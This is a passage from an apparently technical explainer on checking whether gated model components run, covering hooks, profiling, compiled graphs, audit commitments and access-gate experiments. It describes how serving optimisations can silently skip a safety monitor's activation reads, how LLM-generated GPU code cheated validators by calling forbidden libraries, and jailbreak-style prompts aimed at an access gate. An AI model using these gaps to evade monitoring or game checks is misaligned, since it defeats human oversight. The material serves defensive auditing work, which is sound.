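which should turn the output from a into b. After layer 20 of 24, it succeeded in 79 of 80 addition steps and in all 80 multiplication steps. After layer 19, it changed 38 of the addition steps and none of the multiplication steps. At any point up to layer 15, it changed nothing. Yet those first 15 layers ran in full on every step. A patch without effect shows that this particular change to the vector didn't alter the output, and it says little about whether the layer computed anything.

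#### Self-repair

An ablation can also leave the answer unchanged because later layers compensate for the missing component, an effect researchers call self-repair. Suppose a component writes c = 1 into the residual stream, and a later neuron adds max(0, 1 − c). In the intact model, the neuron adds 0, and the total is 1. If the engineer removes the component, c falls to 0, the neuron adds 1, and the total is still 1. Based on the answer alone, she would conclude that the model disregarded the component, although it supplied the whole total in the intact model.

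The rescaling step between layers can have a similar effect without any backup neuron. Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and a component adds another (3, 4). Dividing the sum, (6, 8), by its length of 10 gives (0.6, 0.8). Without the component, dividing (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives the same result. In ordinary language models, removing an attention head can lead later heads to contribute more of the same information, though they usually compensate only partially.

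The engineer can detect self-repair by looking at the stream right after the component, before later layers act. She can also hold the later components at the values they had in the intact run. In the backup neuron example, this keeps the backup neuron's contribution at 0, so removing the component lowers the total from 1 to 0.

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Later layers were trained on a residual stream that included the component's output, so replacing that output with zero may give them vectors unlike any they saw in training. Part of the drop in performance then comes from the unfamiliar vectors rather than the missing information. Replacing the output with its average, or with the output from a similar input, reduces this problem.

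Closing a gate ablates the component behind it. If a hospital closes the gate on its patient-records adapter and the model still answers a question correctly, the test shows that the model can answer without the adapter. The adapter may well have contributed to that answer when the gate was open.

#### Probing for the gate

Probes read a model's vectors, so they can complement the tests that change them. The engineer could run the same prompts with the gate open and closed, and train a probe to predict the setting from y. In the toy layer, the first coordinate is −1 when the gate is open and 1 when it is closed, so the probe would always be right. It would also detect the attenuated adapter, as long as numerical noise is smaller than the difference between 0.9 and 1.

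No probe of y can separate masked, skipped and absent adapters, because they produce the same vector. If a probe seems to separate them, the likely explanation is a difference in batching or prompts. For example, if doctors and receptionists ask different questions, a probe can learn to distinguish the questions and appear to detect the adapter.

The logit lens, a probe that needs no training, applies the model's final readout to the hidden vector of an earlier layer. In Sketchpad, the correct output became and stayed the top token at a median depth of 19 layers for addition and 20 for multiplication, which fits Mohsenvand's interventions. Up to layer 15, the correct output was the top token for at most 13% of steps. But the lens can miss information that an earlier layer holds in a form the final readout can't decode, so finding nothing with the lens doesn't show that a component was idle.

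The table gives the expected value of y in the toy layer for each test, or describes the result if there is no such value. The changes to BAx come before the gate.

| Test | Disregarded | Attenuated | Masked by multiplying | Masked by selecting | Skipped | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (−1, 2) | (0.9, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Force g to 1 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | error or (1, 2) |
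| Replace B with (6, 4) | (−5, −2) | (0.7, 1.8) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | nothing to replace |
| Fill A with NaN | (NaN, NaN) | (NaN, NaN) | (NaN, NaN) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | nothing to replace |
| Derivative dy/dg | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | no path | no path |
| Remove A and B | error | error | error | error | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Compare y with the base model | different | different | equal | equal | equal | equal |
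| Set BAx to zero | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | nothing to change | nothing to change |
| Patch BAx with (4, 0) | (5, 2) | (1.2, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | nothing to change | nothing to change |
| Probe y for an adapter effect | detects it | detects it if noise is low | finds none | finds none | finds none | finds none |

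## Tests that record which operations ran

The engineer can't delete the patient-records adapter from the hospital's live server while doctors are using it, so she can remove weights only from a copy of the model. On the live server, she can record which operations the software runs during real requests. If the adapter is skipped when its gate is closed, the record should show no calls to the adapter and no operations with its matrices. A broken counter would also show zero, so she should first check that it registers the adapter when the gate is open.

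### The gate's own log

Many services log each access decision. This record is easy to obtain, but it is weak evidence because the log entry and the adapter's arithmetic are separate steps:

```
log(request, allowed)
delta = B @ (A @ x)
y = where(allowed, W @ x + delta, W @ x)
```

For the receptionist's request, `allowed` is false and the log records a denial, but the program still computes the adapter's result and then discards it. A log with a thousand denials and no approvals proves only that the gate denied access a thousand times. It doesn't show whether the program ran the adapter anyway, or whether other code reached the adapter without going through the gate.

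The engineer still needs the log to tell what should have run, because the other records show only what did. She can find a denied request during which the adapter ran only by combining the log with those records.

### Forward hooks

A PyTorch model consists of modules, named building blocks such as a layer or a single matrix. A forward hook is code attached to a module that runs whenever the program calls that module. A hook that counts calls doesn't rely on the gate's decision, so its count is independent of the log. When the gate is closed, a hook on the module that holds A counts one call per forward pass in the toy layer's multiplying and selecting programs, and none in the branching program. Huang and Singh counted calls to their private experts this way.

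In PEFT, the module that wraps an adapted matrix also applies the original matrix W, so a hook there counts a call even when the adapter is disabled. The hook should go on the inner modules that hold A and B instead.

A zero count proves only that the program didn't call the module. Code can also read A directly and pass it to a multiplication routine, which doesn't trigger the hook. This often happens with experts, because many libraries store the weights of all experts in one large array and process them with a single routine. The experts then have no separate modules, and a hook on the whole layer runs no matter which experts the router selects.

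#### Compiled programs

PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, turns a model's Python code into a faster program. It originally ignored hooks, according to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023). It now includes most hooks installed before compilation, but by default it doesn't check for hooks added or changed later. If an engineer adds a counting hook to a compiled model, the count can stay at zero however often the adapter runs. A setting makes the compiler check for such changes, but this slows the program somewhat. For some modules, a hook also makes PyTorch run the module outside the compiled program, so the engineer tests a different program from the one that serves users.

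Compilation can remove the gate. A compiled program relies on assumptions about the model, and checks called guards test whether they still hold. When a guard fails, PyTorch has to recompile, as *Inside torch.compile Guards* (2025) explains. If the gate is an ordinary Python value and is closed during compilation, the compiler can leave the adapter out of the program. The adapter is then skipped until the gate opens and a guard fails. The serving engine vLLM drops these guards, according to its *torch compile* documentation, so an engineer can't assume that changing a gate or hook will trigger recompilation there.

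#### Recorded GPU work

Serving engines also replay CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations. A Python hook runs during recording but not during replays. If the recording includes the adapter's multiplications, the engine can repeat them for thousands of tokens without changing the hook's count.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, had to solve this problem for a safety monitor. Their system, LMSM, reads a model's activations as it generates text and can replace the answer with a refusal if it finds signs of harmful content. If the engine silently skips the step that reads the activations, a harmful answer could get through. Besides graph replay, they name two optimizations that can make the engine skip this step: reusing cached results when a prompt begins with text the engine has already processed, and splitting long prompts across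 several steps.

LMSM checks its observations before and during serving. At startup, it confirms that it can read each required activation from the right module, that the vectors have the expected width, and that the reading step ran while the engine started. It also checks that it supports the engine's settings. If any of these checks fails, it reports the problem and does not start.

During serving, LMSM keeps a record for each request. The record notes whether an observation arrived for every token position that the operator's policy requires, and whether each scheduled evaluation ran. At the end, the request gets one of three outcomes:

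- Execution failed: an observation is missing, or an evaluation that was due did not run.
- Not reached: the answer ended before a scheduled evaluation.
- Completed: every required observation and evaluation took place.

To read activations during a replay, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues put the reading step inside the recorded graph. On each replay, the GPU copies the activations to a fixed place in memory and writes the current step number next to them. LMSM compares that number with the expected one to detect activations left over from an earlier step. It also includes its settings in the label under which vLLM stores each compiled program, so that vLLM doesn't reuse a program that lacks the reading step.

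Tests of LMSM removed the reading step after startup for 384 requests and dropped a single observation for another 32. LMSM detected all 416 failures and returned only a fixed refusal. With the reading step inside the compiled graph, the server kept at least 96% of its normal speed. A version that used a Python hook required the engine to run without compiled graphs and kept only 35–49%.

A record also has to belong to the right request. Requests move between rows in a batch as others finish and new ones arrive. When Zhang, Ruan and colleagues stored the records by row and didn't clear them between requests, one policy changed 904 of its 1,704 decisions. If the hospital made the same mistake, it could attribute the doctor's adapter calls to the receptionist.

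LMSM confirms that a required step ran, so a missing observation means failure. The engineer wants evidence that the adapter did not run, so a missing observation is the expected result when the adapter is closed. She could adapt the design by using two counters, though the paper didn't test this. One counter would write the step number on every forward pass, and the other would do so only with the adapter's multiplications. If the first is up to date and the second hasn't changed, the recording works and the program didn't reach the second counter.

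Even then, a count of zero doesn't cover a cached prefix from an earlier request. LMSM handles cached prompts by reading the last prompt token, which vLLM always computes. An engineer who wants to check every token has to turn off prefix reuse or trace where the cache came from.

### Traces of operations and GPU kernels

A profiler records a program's activity from outside the model's code. It can list framework operations, such as matrix multiplications in PyTorch, or GPU kernels, which are the small programs that the GPU runs. Framework operations are easier to match to parts of the model, but the kernel list also includes GPU work that bypasses the framework.

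The engineer can predict how many operations an adapter should add. In the toy layer, Wx takes one matrix multiplication and BAx takes two more. An adapter that changes four matrices in each of a model's 24 layers changes 96 matrices, so it adds 192 multiplications to a forward pass. If those 192 multiplications still occur during a denied request, that suggests the adapter ran. If they occur when she forces the gate open but not when she forces it closed, the program probably skips the adapter when the gate is closed.

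Fused operations make this count harder to interpret. To save time, a compiler may combine several steps into one kernel, such as multiplying by B, applying the gate and adding the result to Wx. A server may also use one kernel for the adapters of several requests. The number of kernel launches then doesn't equal the number of multiplications, and the kernel names might not identify the adapter.

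A LoRA kernel can launch even when no adapter is active. andylolu2 (2025), a vLLM contributor, reported that the engine recorded its CUDA graphs only with LoRA operations included, so turning on LoRA support slowed ordinary requests even when none used an adapter. The proposed change records a second set of graphs without LoRA operations and uses it when no request in the batch uses an adapter. If the doctor's request is in the batch, the receptionist's row still goes through a graph with LoRA operations, although they may do nothing for her row.

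The graph also doesn't show which adapter ran. According to vLLM's *lora utils* documentation, the engine records graphs for different numbers of active adapters, not for particular ones. With one setting off, it records only two graphs, one for no active adapters and one sized for the maximum number. The same graph can therefore serve the patient-records adapter or a harmless public one. To find out which ran, the engineer needs the kernel's input data, which assigns an adapter to each row, or a test such as filling the restricted adapter with NaN.

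A complete trace with no kernel that could have used A or B is strong evidence that the adapter was skipped on that GPU during the recorded period. This evidence doesn't cover other GPUs or the CPU. Graph replay makes it harder to get a complete trace. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Cuda graph profiling questions*, the profiling software can trace the individual kernels inside a graph, but this slows the program. A hardware feature greatly reduces the slowdown, but only NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support it.

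Two other forum users describe traces with missing kernels. In *Why can't get cuda kernel for vllm in nsight system*, a user profiled vLLM with tracing inside graphs turned on and got no CUDA kernels, although the test script ran an eight-billion-parameter model. In *CUDA HW stops tracing cuda activities*, the list of kernels ended suddenly while measured GPU activity stayed high. Both traces would give a count of zero for an adapter that ran during the missing part, so the engineer should check that the trace contains the base model's own multiplications up to the last token.

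### Combining traces with interventions

A trace can show that an operation ran without showing whether the answer depended on it. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) combined traces with interventions to check both in GPU code written by language models. For example, if a task asks for a new matrix multiplication kernel, a program can cheat by calling an existing library routine. Comparing outputs won't expose this, because the output is still correct. KernelAudit tests the validators that are supposed to reject such programs, and also checks the programs independently in two ways.

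The first is an intervention. PyTorch sends its operations through a dispatcher, which chooses the routine for each one. KernelAudit uses the dispatcher to find forbidden operations that do a substantial share of the work, then reruns the program with their results replaced by random noise of a similar size. If any output value changes by more than a thousandth of its original size, KernelAudit classifies the output as dependent on the forbidden work.

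The second uses kernel launches, because a program can call a library without going through the dispatcher. KernelAudit records the launches and compares their names with those of 23,666 known kernels from two NVIDIA libraries. Since tasks may allow some library calls, a launch leads to a failing verdict only if it comes from the program being tested and does work that the task forbids. A passing verdict requires evidence that the program did some computation, so an empty trace isn't enough.

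The study found 313 violations of this kind among 716 records. The intervention alone identified 299, launch records alone identified 6, and both identified 8. The launch records revealed library use in a handwritten program whose dispatcher trace was empty, even though library kernels took 99.6% of the GPU time. All six validators accepted the program. Human reviewers also considered it acceptable because it openly declared that it used the library, but they agreed about what had run.

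Li and colleagues included 60 programs that deliberately called a library, and these two checks caught 52. The intervention missed the other eight partly because KernelAudit didn't recognize some operations or underestimated how much work they did.

Applying this approach to gated components is an inference, since KernelAudit tests generated GPU code and not adapters or experts. In the toy layer, the engineer could replace BAx with noise before the gate acts, and record the operations in the same setup:

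| Effect of noise on y | Adapter's multiplications in the trace | Likely state |
|---|---|---|
| y changes | present | active, disregarded or attenuated |
| y stays the same | present | masked |
| no result to replace | missing, but the base model's are present | skipped or absent |

The hospital has promised that the adapter doesn't run for denied requests, so one launch that definitely used the adapter's parameters for such a request breaks the promise, even if the output doesn't depend on that launch.

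The engineer would also need a lower threshold than KernelAudit's. With a gate of 0.0003, replacing BAx = (−2, 0) with (−1, 1) changes y by about 0.03%, so a threshold of 0.1% would misclassify this attenuated adapter as masked.

### Time, memory and energy

Timing needs no access to the model's code, but it can only suggest which operations ran. *Budgeted Attention Allocation* (Nidhi, 2026) compares the same kind of gate with and without skipping. The model sorts news articles into four topics, and a user can set a budget for its attention computation. Each attention head has a sigmoid gate that opens further as the budget rises. The average gate value is the estimate of how much attention computation the model uses.

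To turn these soft gates into hard ones, Nidhi kept only the heads with the highest gate values and wrote a program that doesn't compute the others. At half budget, half the heads run. The test used one CPU thread and 2,000 articles, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Accuracy | Time | Average speed relative to the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, all heads | 84.0% | 2,324 ms | 1.00 |
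| Soft gates, half budget | 84.6% | 2,518 ms | 0.93 |
| Hard skipping, half budget | 82.1% | 1,837 ms | 1.28 |
| Hard skipping, three-quarter budget | 83.9% | 2,135 ms | 1.09 |

The soft gates reduced attention computation to an estimated 0.509 of the full amount, but they saved no time because the program still computed every head. With hard skipping, the model ran 1.28 times as fast at half budget but lost 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. Before an extra round of training with hard gates, its accuracy at this budget was only 74.8%.

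Skipping half the heads doesn't halve the total time, because the rest of the model still runs. In a second test, Nidhi removed half the heads from BERT-Mini, a small pretrained model. This cut the estimated arithmetic in its layers by 19.2%, and the measured time fell by about 16%. An engineer interpreting a change in latency should first estimate how much time the component could take.

For an adapter, that amount may be too small to measure. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a rank of 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W, so the adapter adds about 0.8% to that matrix's multiplications. In Nidhi's table, the standard deviation of the times across training runs was between 2% and 13% of the average, so the engineer couldn't tell whether the program skipped the adapter. On a GPU, starting the extra kernels can take longer than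 the arithmetic, so an adapter may add more time than this estimate suggests.

Unchanged latency doesn't prove that the adapter ran, even with precise measurements. Suppose a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds without the adapter and 20.5 with it. If the server runs the adapter only on the doctor's row but returns the whole batch together, the receptionist also waits 20.5 milliseconds. The dummy adapters and slow gates described earlier can also hide skipping. Lower latency doesn't prove skipping either, because a cached prompt or a less busy server can also reduce it.

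Li and colleagues also tested a timing rule that flagged a program if the program's own kernels took no more than half of the total time, on the assumption that a library might be doing the rest. Human reviewers had labelled 34 programs as violations and 80 as acceptable. The timing rule caught 33 of the violations but also flagged 48 acceptable programs. KernelAudit's two checks caught 29 violations and flagged 14 acceptable programs. Total time includes work outside the program's kernels, so a low share doesn't prove that a library did the forbidden work.

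An engineer should measure time and record kernels in separate runs. NVIDIA warns that its profiler adds overhead, which can make events appear longer.

Memory use mainly shows whether a component could run. If the total never increases enough to hold the adapter's weights, they are probably absent. But many serving engines reserve most of the GPU's memory at startup, so the total may not change when an adapter loads. Loaded weights also take up the same space whether or not the program uses them. A masked adapter needs extra memory for its temporary results, but these may fit into space already reserved.

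Energy meters usually measure a whole device over many operations, so an unchanged reading doesn't show whether a gated component ran. A masked adapter still runs, so closing its gate should save almost no energy. But skipping a small adapter may also save too little to measure, and other requests on the same GPU can hide the difference.

### What an outsider can check

An outside auditor usually sees only a model's answers and how long they take. To learn more, the auditor needs evidence from the provider that is hard to fake. One approach uses a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from data such as the model's weights. The provider publishes the code first and can't later present different data that match it.

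*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses commitments to detect providers who secretly run a cheaper model or use less precise arithmetic. The provider first commits to the full-precision model. For each answer, it then commits to the scores behind every discrete decision, including the choice of the next token and the router's choice of experts. To save space, it can commit to the indices of the top k choices instead.

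The auditor sends requests that look like those of ordinary users, and asks for proof after receiving each answer. The provider then recomputes the answer with the model it committed to, forcing the same discrete decisions as before so that rounding differences don't change the text. The proof shows how far the original scores were from the recomputed ones.

For top-k choices, the distance is the smallest total change in the scores that would make the recorded choice correct. Suppose the recomputed router scores for three experts are 2, 1 and 0.9, and the provider recorded the first and third experts as the top two. The distance is 0.1, which could be a rounding difference. If the provider had recorded the second and third, the distance would be 1.1. Many large distances suggest that the provider ran a different model.

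Checking a small random sample is enough to catch frequent cheating. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects only 1% of the bad answers, each audit has a 0.1% chance of finding one. After 3,000 audits, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − 0.1 · 0.01)^3000 ≈ 95%.

In the experiments, keeping the necessary records slowed the server by at most 1%. The proof took 400 to 900 times as long as normal generation, but the provider needs it only for audited requests.

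IMMACULATE binds the provider to a model and to its recorded decisions, but not to running only the selected experts. A server that runs every expert and masks the unselected ones, as MaxText's `dense_matmul` does, would commit to the same router choices as a server that skips them, and its scores would differ only by rounding. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude cheating that increases the provider's computation. They assume the provider wants to save money, whereas a hospital that accidentally runs a restricted adapter does more computation than it promised.

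In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) proposes that the provider commit to a trace of the model's activations. The trace contains each token's 32 strongest features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features. The provider commits to the trace before learning which tokens the auditor will check, so it cannot prepare a false trace for only those tokens. The commitment adds at most 2.1% to the computing time in batches of 32.

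But the commitment doesn't prove that the trace came from the computation that produced the answer. A provider could generate the answer with one model and run the advertised model alongside it to produce the trace. Liu relies partly on cost to discourage this. Running the advertised model takes about 97% as long as honest service, which makes the fraud less profitable, but the method can't rule out extra computation.

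Zero-knowledge proofs give stronger evidence about the output by letting a provider prove that it follows from a given model and input without revealing the model's weights. Liu cites a slowdown of 1,000 to 10,000 times for one such method. According to Guo and colleagues, existing systems for language models work only with integer arithmetic. If the proof uses a model without the patient-records adapter, it can show that the output doesn't depend on that adapter, but the server could still have run the adapter separately and discarded its result.

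Trusted hardware runs software in an isolated part of a machine and issues a signed statement of which program it loaded. If the auditor can inspect that program and confirm that it checks the gate before using the adapter, the statement supports the claim that the program skipped the adapter. This evidence depends on the hardware's security and on the compiled program, which may differ from the source code. The request must also remain encrypted outside the isolated part, or the operator could run the adapter on a copy of the request elsewhere. Guo and colleagues report a slowdown of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs.

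The trusted hardware has to handle the original request. In IMMACULATE's prototype, it runs only the later recomputation, so it can't show what else the server did while producing the answer. LMSM's records rely on an honest operator. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues suggest moving these records into trusted hardware, which could let users check which policy their answer passed. If the same setup included counters for a restricted adapter, it could also give an outsider evidence that the adapter did not run, but they haven't built or tested it.

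These commitments and proofs of the result cannot show that a named component did not run. Trusted hardware can support that claim for a particular program and machine. The claim is easiest to check if denied requests go to a machine that never receives the adapter's weights, because the auditor then doesn't have to verify a gate.

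## An experiment comparing private experts with a gated adapter

In an August 2026 preprint, Huang and Singh, two independent researchers, counted how often restricted components ran when a service denied access to them. They gave the same model two kinds of restricted component. Under "deny", they recorded no calls to the private experts and 1,225 to a LoRA adapter behind a gate. These numbers come from the team's own code and logs, and by early October 2026 the study had no known replication or published criticism.

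### Masking experts before the router chooses

The main experiments use Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers, which runs 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer. Huang and Singh froze all its parameters and added 16 private experts to each of the last two layers. They trained these experts on 8,524 examples of tool use, in which a model must call an outside program with the right arguments. The private experts hold 151 million parameters, about 0.5% of the model. A second version adds 16 private experts to each of two layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat.

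The access decision comes from metadata that the service attaches to a request, and never from the prompt. Only a field named `allow_private` with the Boolean value true opens the gate. A missing field, a misspelt name or the text "true" in place of the Boolean value all count as "deny". In the layers with private experts, the program adds a mask to the router's score for each expert e before top-k selection:

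z'_e = z_e + m_e,

where m_e is 0 for experts in the permitted pool and −∞ for all others.

Suppose two public experts score 1 and 0, two private experts score 3 and 2, and the router selects one expert. Under "deny", the mask sets both private scores to −∞, so the router selects the public expert with a score of 1. Under "allow", the mask removes the public experts instead, and the router selects the private expert with a score of 3. An authorized request therefore uses only private experts in these two layers, and a denied request uses only the original public ones.

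The permitted pool must contain at least k experts. If only six were permitted under a top-8 rule, a typical selection routine would still return eight, including two with a score of −∞. The program might then run those two and multiply their outputs by zero. The Qwen model avoids this problem because its pools contain 128 and 16 experts.

The mask controls only which experts the router selects. In MaxText's `dense_matmul`, every private expert would still run on every token, even though a log of the router's choices would show no mistakes.

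The nearest independent check covers only the masking step. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, applied the same kind of mask to Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model, to find out whether groups of experts serve particular languages or skills. Selections of the masked experts fell from thousands to zero. This confirms that the mask stops the router from selecting those experts, but the test did not count how often they were executed.

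### Three claims

Huang and Singh make three claims about their design and test each one separately:

- Non-participation: if access is denied, no private expert executes during the request. In symbols, Exec(T) ∩ E_priv = ∅, where Exec(T) is the set of experts that run during request T and E_priv is the set of private experts.
- Isolation of training: training changes the private experts and their router, and leaves every original parameter as it was.
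- Usefulness: on a stated set of tasks, the model scores higher with the private experts than the original model does.

Non-participation means that the private experts are skipped for denied requests. They stay loaded, because the same model serves both allowed and denied requests. Skipping them doesn't guarantee that a denied user gets a model without the skill, because the original parameters may already provide it.

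To check whether training was isolated, Huang and Singh compared a fingerprint of the original parameters before and after training. The fingerprint stayed the same in three runs with different random seeds, while all 32 private experts received tokens and updates. This shows that training didn't alter the public model, but not which experts run later.

### Execution when access is denied

The stress test had 64 scenarios with 152 access decisions, 56 of them "allow" and 96 "deny". In some scenarios, users told the model to ignore the denial, posed as an administrator, or named the private tools. Others had missing or malformed metadata, mixed authorized and unauthorized requests in one batch, or switched access on and off. In all 96 denied cases, the router selected no private expert.

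Prompt attacks are the least informative part of this test, because the prompt is not an input to the access decision. Mixed batches and caches are more likely to expose a programming error. In the mixed batches, authorized and denied rows alternated, and only the authorized rows reached private experts. The server also labels each key-value cache with the access decision that applied when it was created, and rejects a cache before the model runs if its label doesn't match the current request's access decision.

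The caches need this label even though the private experts are near the end of the model. The output of the experts in the second-to-last layer enters the last layer's attention block through the residual stream, so the last layer's cached keys and values depend on those experts.

The route logs record only the router's choices, so Huang and Singh also attached forward hooks to all 32 private experts. The hooks counted 931 calls, which processed 11,616 rows. Each row is one token's vector sent to one expert. The route logs gave the same number of rows. When denied requests ran on their own, the hooks counted no calls.

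This agreement is the best evidence in the study that unselected private experts are skipped. If the program had run every expert and masked the results, the hooks would have counted far more rows than the router selected. Huang and Singh acknowledge that their hooks do not prove skipping at the level of GPU kernels.

### The 1,225 calls

For comparison, Huang and Singh trained a LoRA adapter on the same data, with almost exactly as many parameters as the private experts. The adapter changes three matrices in each of the 128 public experts in each of the last two layers, or 768 matrices in total. Each matrix has its own A and B, which makes 1,536 small modules, and each module had a hook.

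After they had fixed the main experiment, Huang and Singh put this adapter behind a gate that was supposed to disable it for denied requests. They ran 200 requests with the gate open, closed and open again:

| Gate | Calls to the adapter's modules |
|---|---|
| Open | 2,887,794 |
| Closed | 1,225 |
| Open again | 2,887,794 |

The outputs in the two open runs were identical byte for byte, so closing the gate had no lasting effect.

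The closed gate skipped the adapter nearly everywhere, rather than running it and multiplying its output by zero. The adapter recorded 0.042% as many calls with the gate closed as with it open, whereas a masked adapter would have recorded roughly as many. But the adapter still ran occasionally, so an operator who had promised that it never runs for denied requests would have broken that promise.

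Huang and Singh report these calls without explaining them. The totals support some inferences but don't settle the cause. When a selected expert runs with the adapter on, it should call six modules, an A and a B for each of its three matrices. The total for the open gate fits this, since 2,887,794 is 6 × 481,299. But 1,225 is odd, so at least one A or B must have run without its partner, even though ordinary LoRA code always calls them as a pair.

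One possible explanation is that the whole adapter was on briefly. A single pass over a long prompt can reach nearly every expert and produce up to 1,536 calls, so one pass could account for all 1,225. About 13 passes that each generate one token for one request could also account for them, at 96 calls per pass. The closed run came after an open one, and a switch that took effect slightly late would produce calls like these. A late switch alone wouldn't explain why the number of calls is odd.

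A fault in a single module would also fit the count. With the gate open, each of the 1,536 modules received 1,880 calls on average. If the switch failed to reach one module, and that module belonged to a less frequently used expert, it could have received 1,225 calls over the whole run. This would explain the odd number, but only if the code can run an A without its B.

These faults would need different repairs and would affect different numbers of users. A late switch might expose only the first denied request, while a module without a working switch would run for many of the 200 requests. Counts for each module and each forward pass would distinguish the faults, but the total alone doesn't.

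### Would another switch have recorded none?

Probably, if it covered every module for the whole request. In PyTorch's torchtune library, the LoRA layer first computes the original matrix's output and then checks a setting called `disabled`:

```
out = W @ x
if disabled:
    return out
return out + scale * (B @ (A @ x))
```

When `disabled` is true, the function returns before it reaches A or B, so hooks on those modules should count nothing.

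The switch can still fail in ways that resemble both explanations of the 1,225 calls. According to PyTorch's *disable_adapter* page, the function that closes the gate sets `disabled` on each module in the model that has the expected attributes, then restores the original settings when the program leaves the protected block. The adapter would still run in a forward pass just outside that block, or inside the block in a custom module that lacked one of the attributes.

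This could go wrong in fewer places with the private experts, because one mask per layer removes the whole pool. In a design like torchtune's, the adapter has a separate setting for each of its 768 matrices. Huang and Singh similarly conclude that the private pool is easier to audit, and they limit their finding to this implementation of the adapter.

The comparison also favours the private experts because Huang and Singh accepted a trained version of them only after it passed checks for zero execution. The adapter's gate was added late, and nobody repaired it after the calls appeared.

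The hook tests also differ greatly in size, with 931 calls recorded on the private experts and almost 2.9 million on the adapter with the gate open. A leak at the adapter's rate of 0.042% would produce only about 0.4 calls in a test with 931 authorized calls, so the hooks could easily have missed it. The route logs from the larger benchmarks also show no private selections, which makes such a leak less likely, but those logs don't record execution directly. A fairer comparison would put hooks on the private experts for the same 200 requests.

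### What the scores and transcripts suggest

The 200 requests came from two benchmarks of 100 each. One resembled the training data, and the other, ToolFailBench, came from outside it. On ToolFailBench, the main score covers the 75 tasks that require a tool. Converted to whole tasks, the results for the two gated systems were:

| | Private experts | Gated LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| ToolFailBench, allow | 54 of 75 | 54 of 75 |
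| ToolFailBench, deny | 41 of 75 | 41 of 75 |
| Training-like tasks, allow | 61 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Training-like tasks, deny | 56 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Recorded under deny | no expert selections | 1,225 module calls |

The hooks show that one of the two gates let some computation through. An auditor with only the ToolFailBench scores would conclude that both gates work equally well, because the two systems have identical scores and both lose 13 tasks when the gate closes.

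On the training-like tasks, the adapter's score rose from 54 to 57 when its gate closed. The difference could be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 9 points in favour of "deny" to 3 in favour of "allow". An auditor who expected a closed gate to lower the score might suspect that the gate was stuck open, even though the adapter's calls had almost disappeared.

Conversely, the text can differ even when no private expert runs. Huang and Singh compared the private-expert model under "deny" with saved outputs of the original model. The texts differed in 15 of 100 training-like tasks and 99 of 100 ToolFailBench tasks, although the router selected no private expert in either set. Treating these differences as signs of execution would have produced 114 false reports of violations.

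Huang and Singh attribute the differences to numerical and scheduling effects between separate batched runs. The denied model and the original model produced identical transcripts on DeepSeek and on a third benchmark for Qwen, which supports this explanation. On ToolFailBench, the original model solved 38 of the 75 tasks in its saved run and the denied model solved 41, so scores can differ by three tasks even when both runs use the same parameters.

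### Whether the private experts helped

The private experts improved tool use on some benchmarks. On ToolFailBench, they scored 54 out of 75, compared with 38 for the original model, and did better on all 16 tasks where the two results differed. The ungated LoRA adapter did almost as well, with 53. On the training-like tasks, the private experts gained only 5 points out of 100. The planned one-sided test gave p = 0.031 for this gain, but a two-sided test gives p = 0.0625. On similar tasks, DeepSeek improved from 9 to 36 correct answers out of 100.

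The private experts gave no benefit in the strictest test, for which Huang and Singh fixed the model, scoring and analysis in advance and opened a sealed set of 160 tool-use tasks only once. The original model solved 24 tasks and the model with private experts solved 23. The router again selected no private expert under "deny", so the access boundary held on these tasks too.

The gains on the other benchmarks make the execution result more meaningful because they show that the trained private experts are useful. A gate that excludes untrained or useless experts would be easy to build, but operators care about excluding useful ones. In a control run with the private experts in place before training, the model scored 49 of 100 and 35 of 75, both below the original model's scores.

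### A key that selects an adapter

LOCKET, a system by Shaaban and Elmahallawy, uses a single special token as a key to select either a revealing adapter or a protective one trained on text with personal details removed. It is different from the 2025 system Locket.

The program chooses an adapter in a separate pass through the model, with all adapters disabled. A small network reads the hidden vector at the key's position, just after the marker that opens every text. Because a token can't attend to later ones, nothing written after the key can change that vector. The network uses the vector to score each adapter and selects the one with the highest score. The program then removes the key from the prompt and generates the answer with the selected adapter.

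Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested this choice on Llama-3.2-1B with 3,922 prompts, including jailbreak attempts, altered keys and genuine keys in the wrong place. The network selected the intended adapter every time. They also put each of the vocabulary's 128,259 tokens in the key's position, and only the genuine key opened the revealing adapter. The token in that position is the network's only input, so this test covers every possible first token for that model and key.

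They then tried to extract private information. In one attack, the model ranked 50 candidates for a name missing from a legal document, where guessing would be right 2% of the time:

| Model | Correct key | Wrong or no key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.8% | 6.3% |

In another attack, they generated 15,000 texts with Llama-3.2-1B and searched them for personal details from the training data. They recovered 46 with the correct key and 3 with a wrong one.

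The key clearly controls how much private information users can get, but it is unclear why a wrong key still sometimes produces correct answers. The protective adapter may have learned clues that remained after names were removed, the base model may have already known some of the answers, or the revealing adapter may still have contributed weakly.

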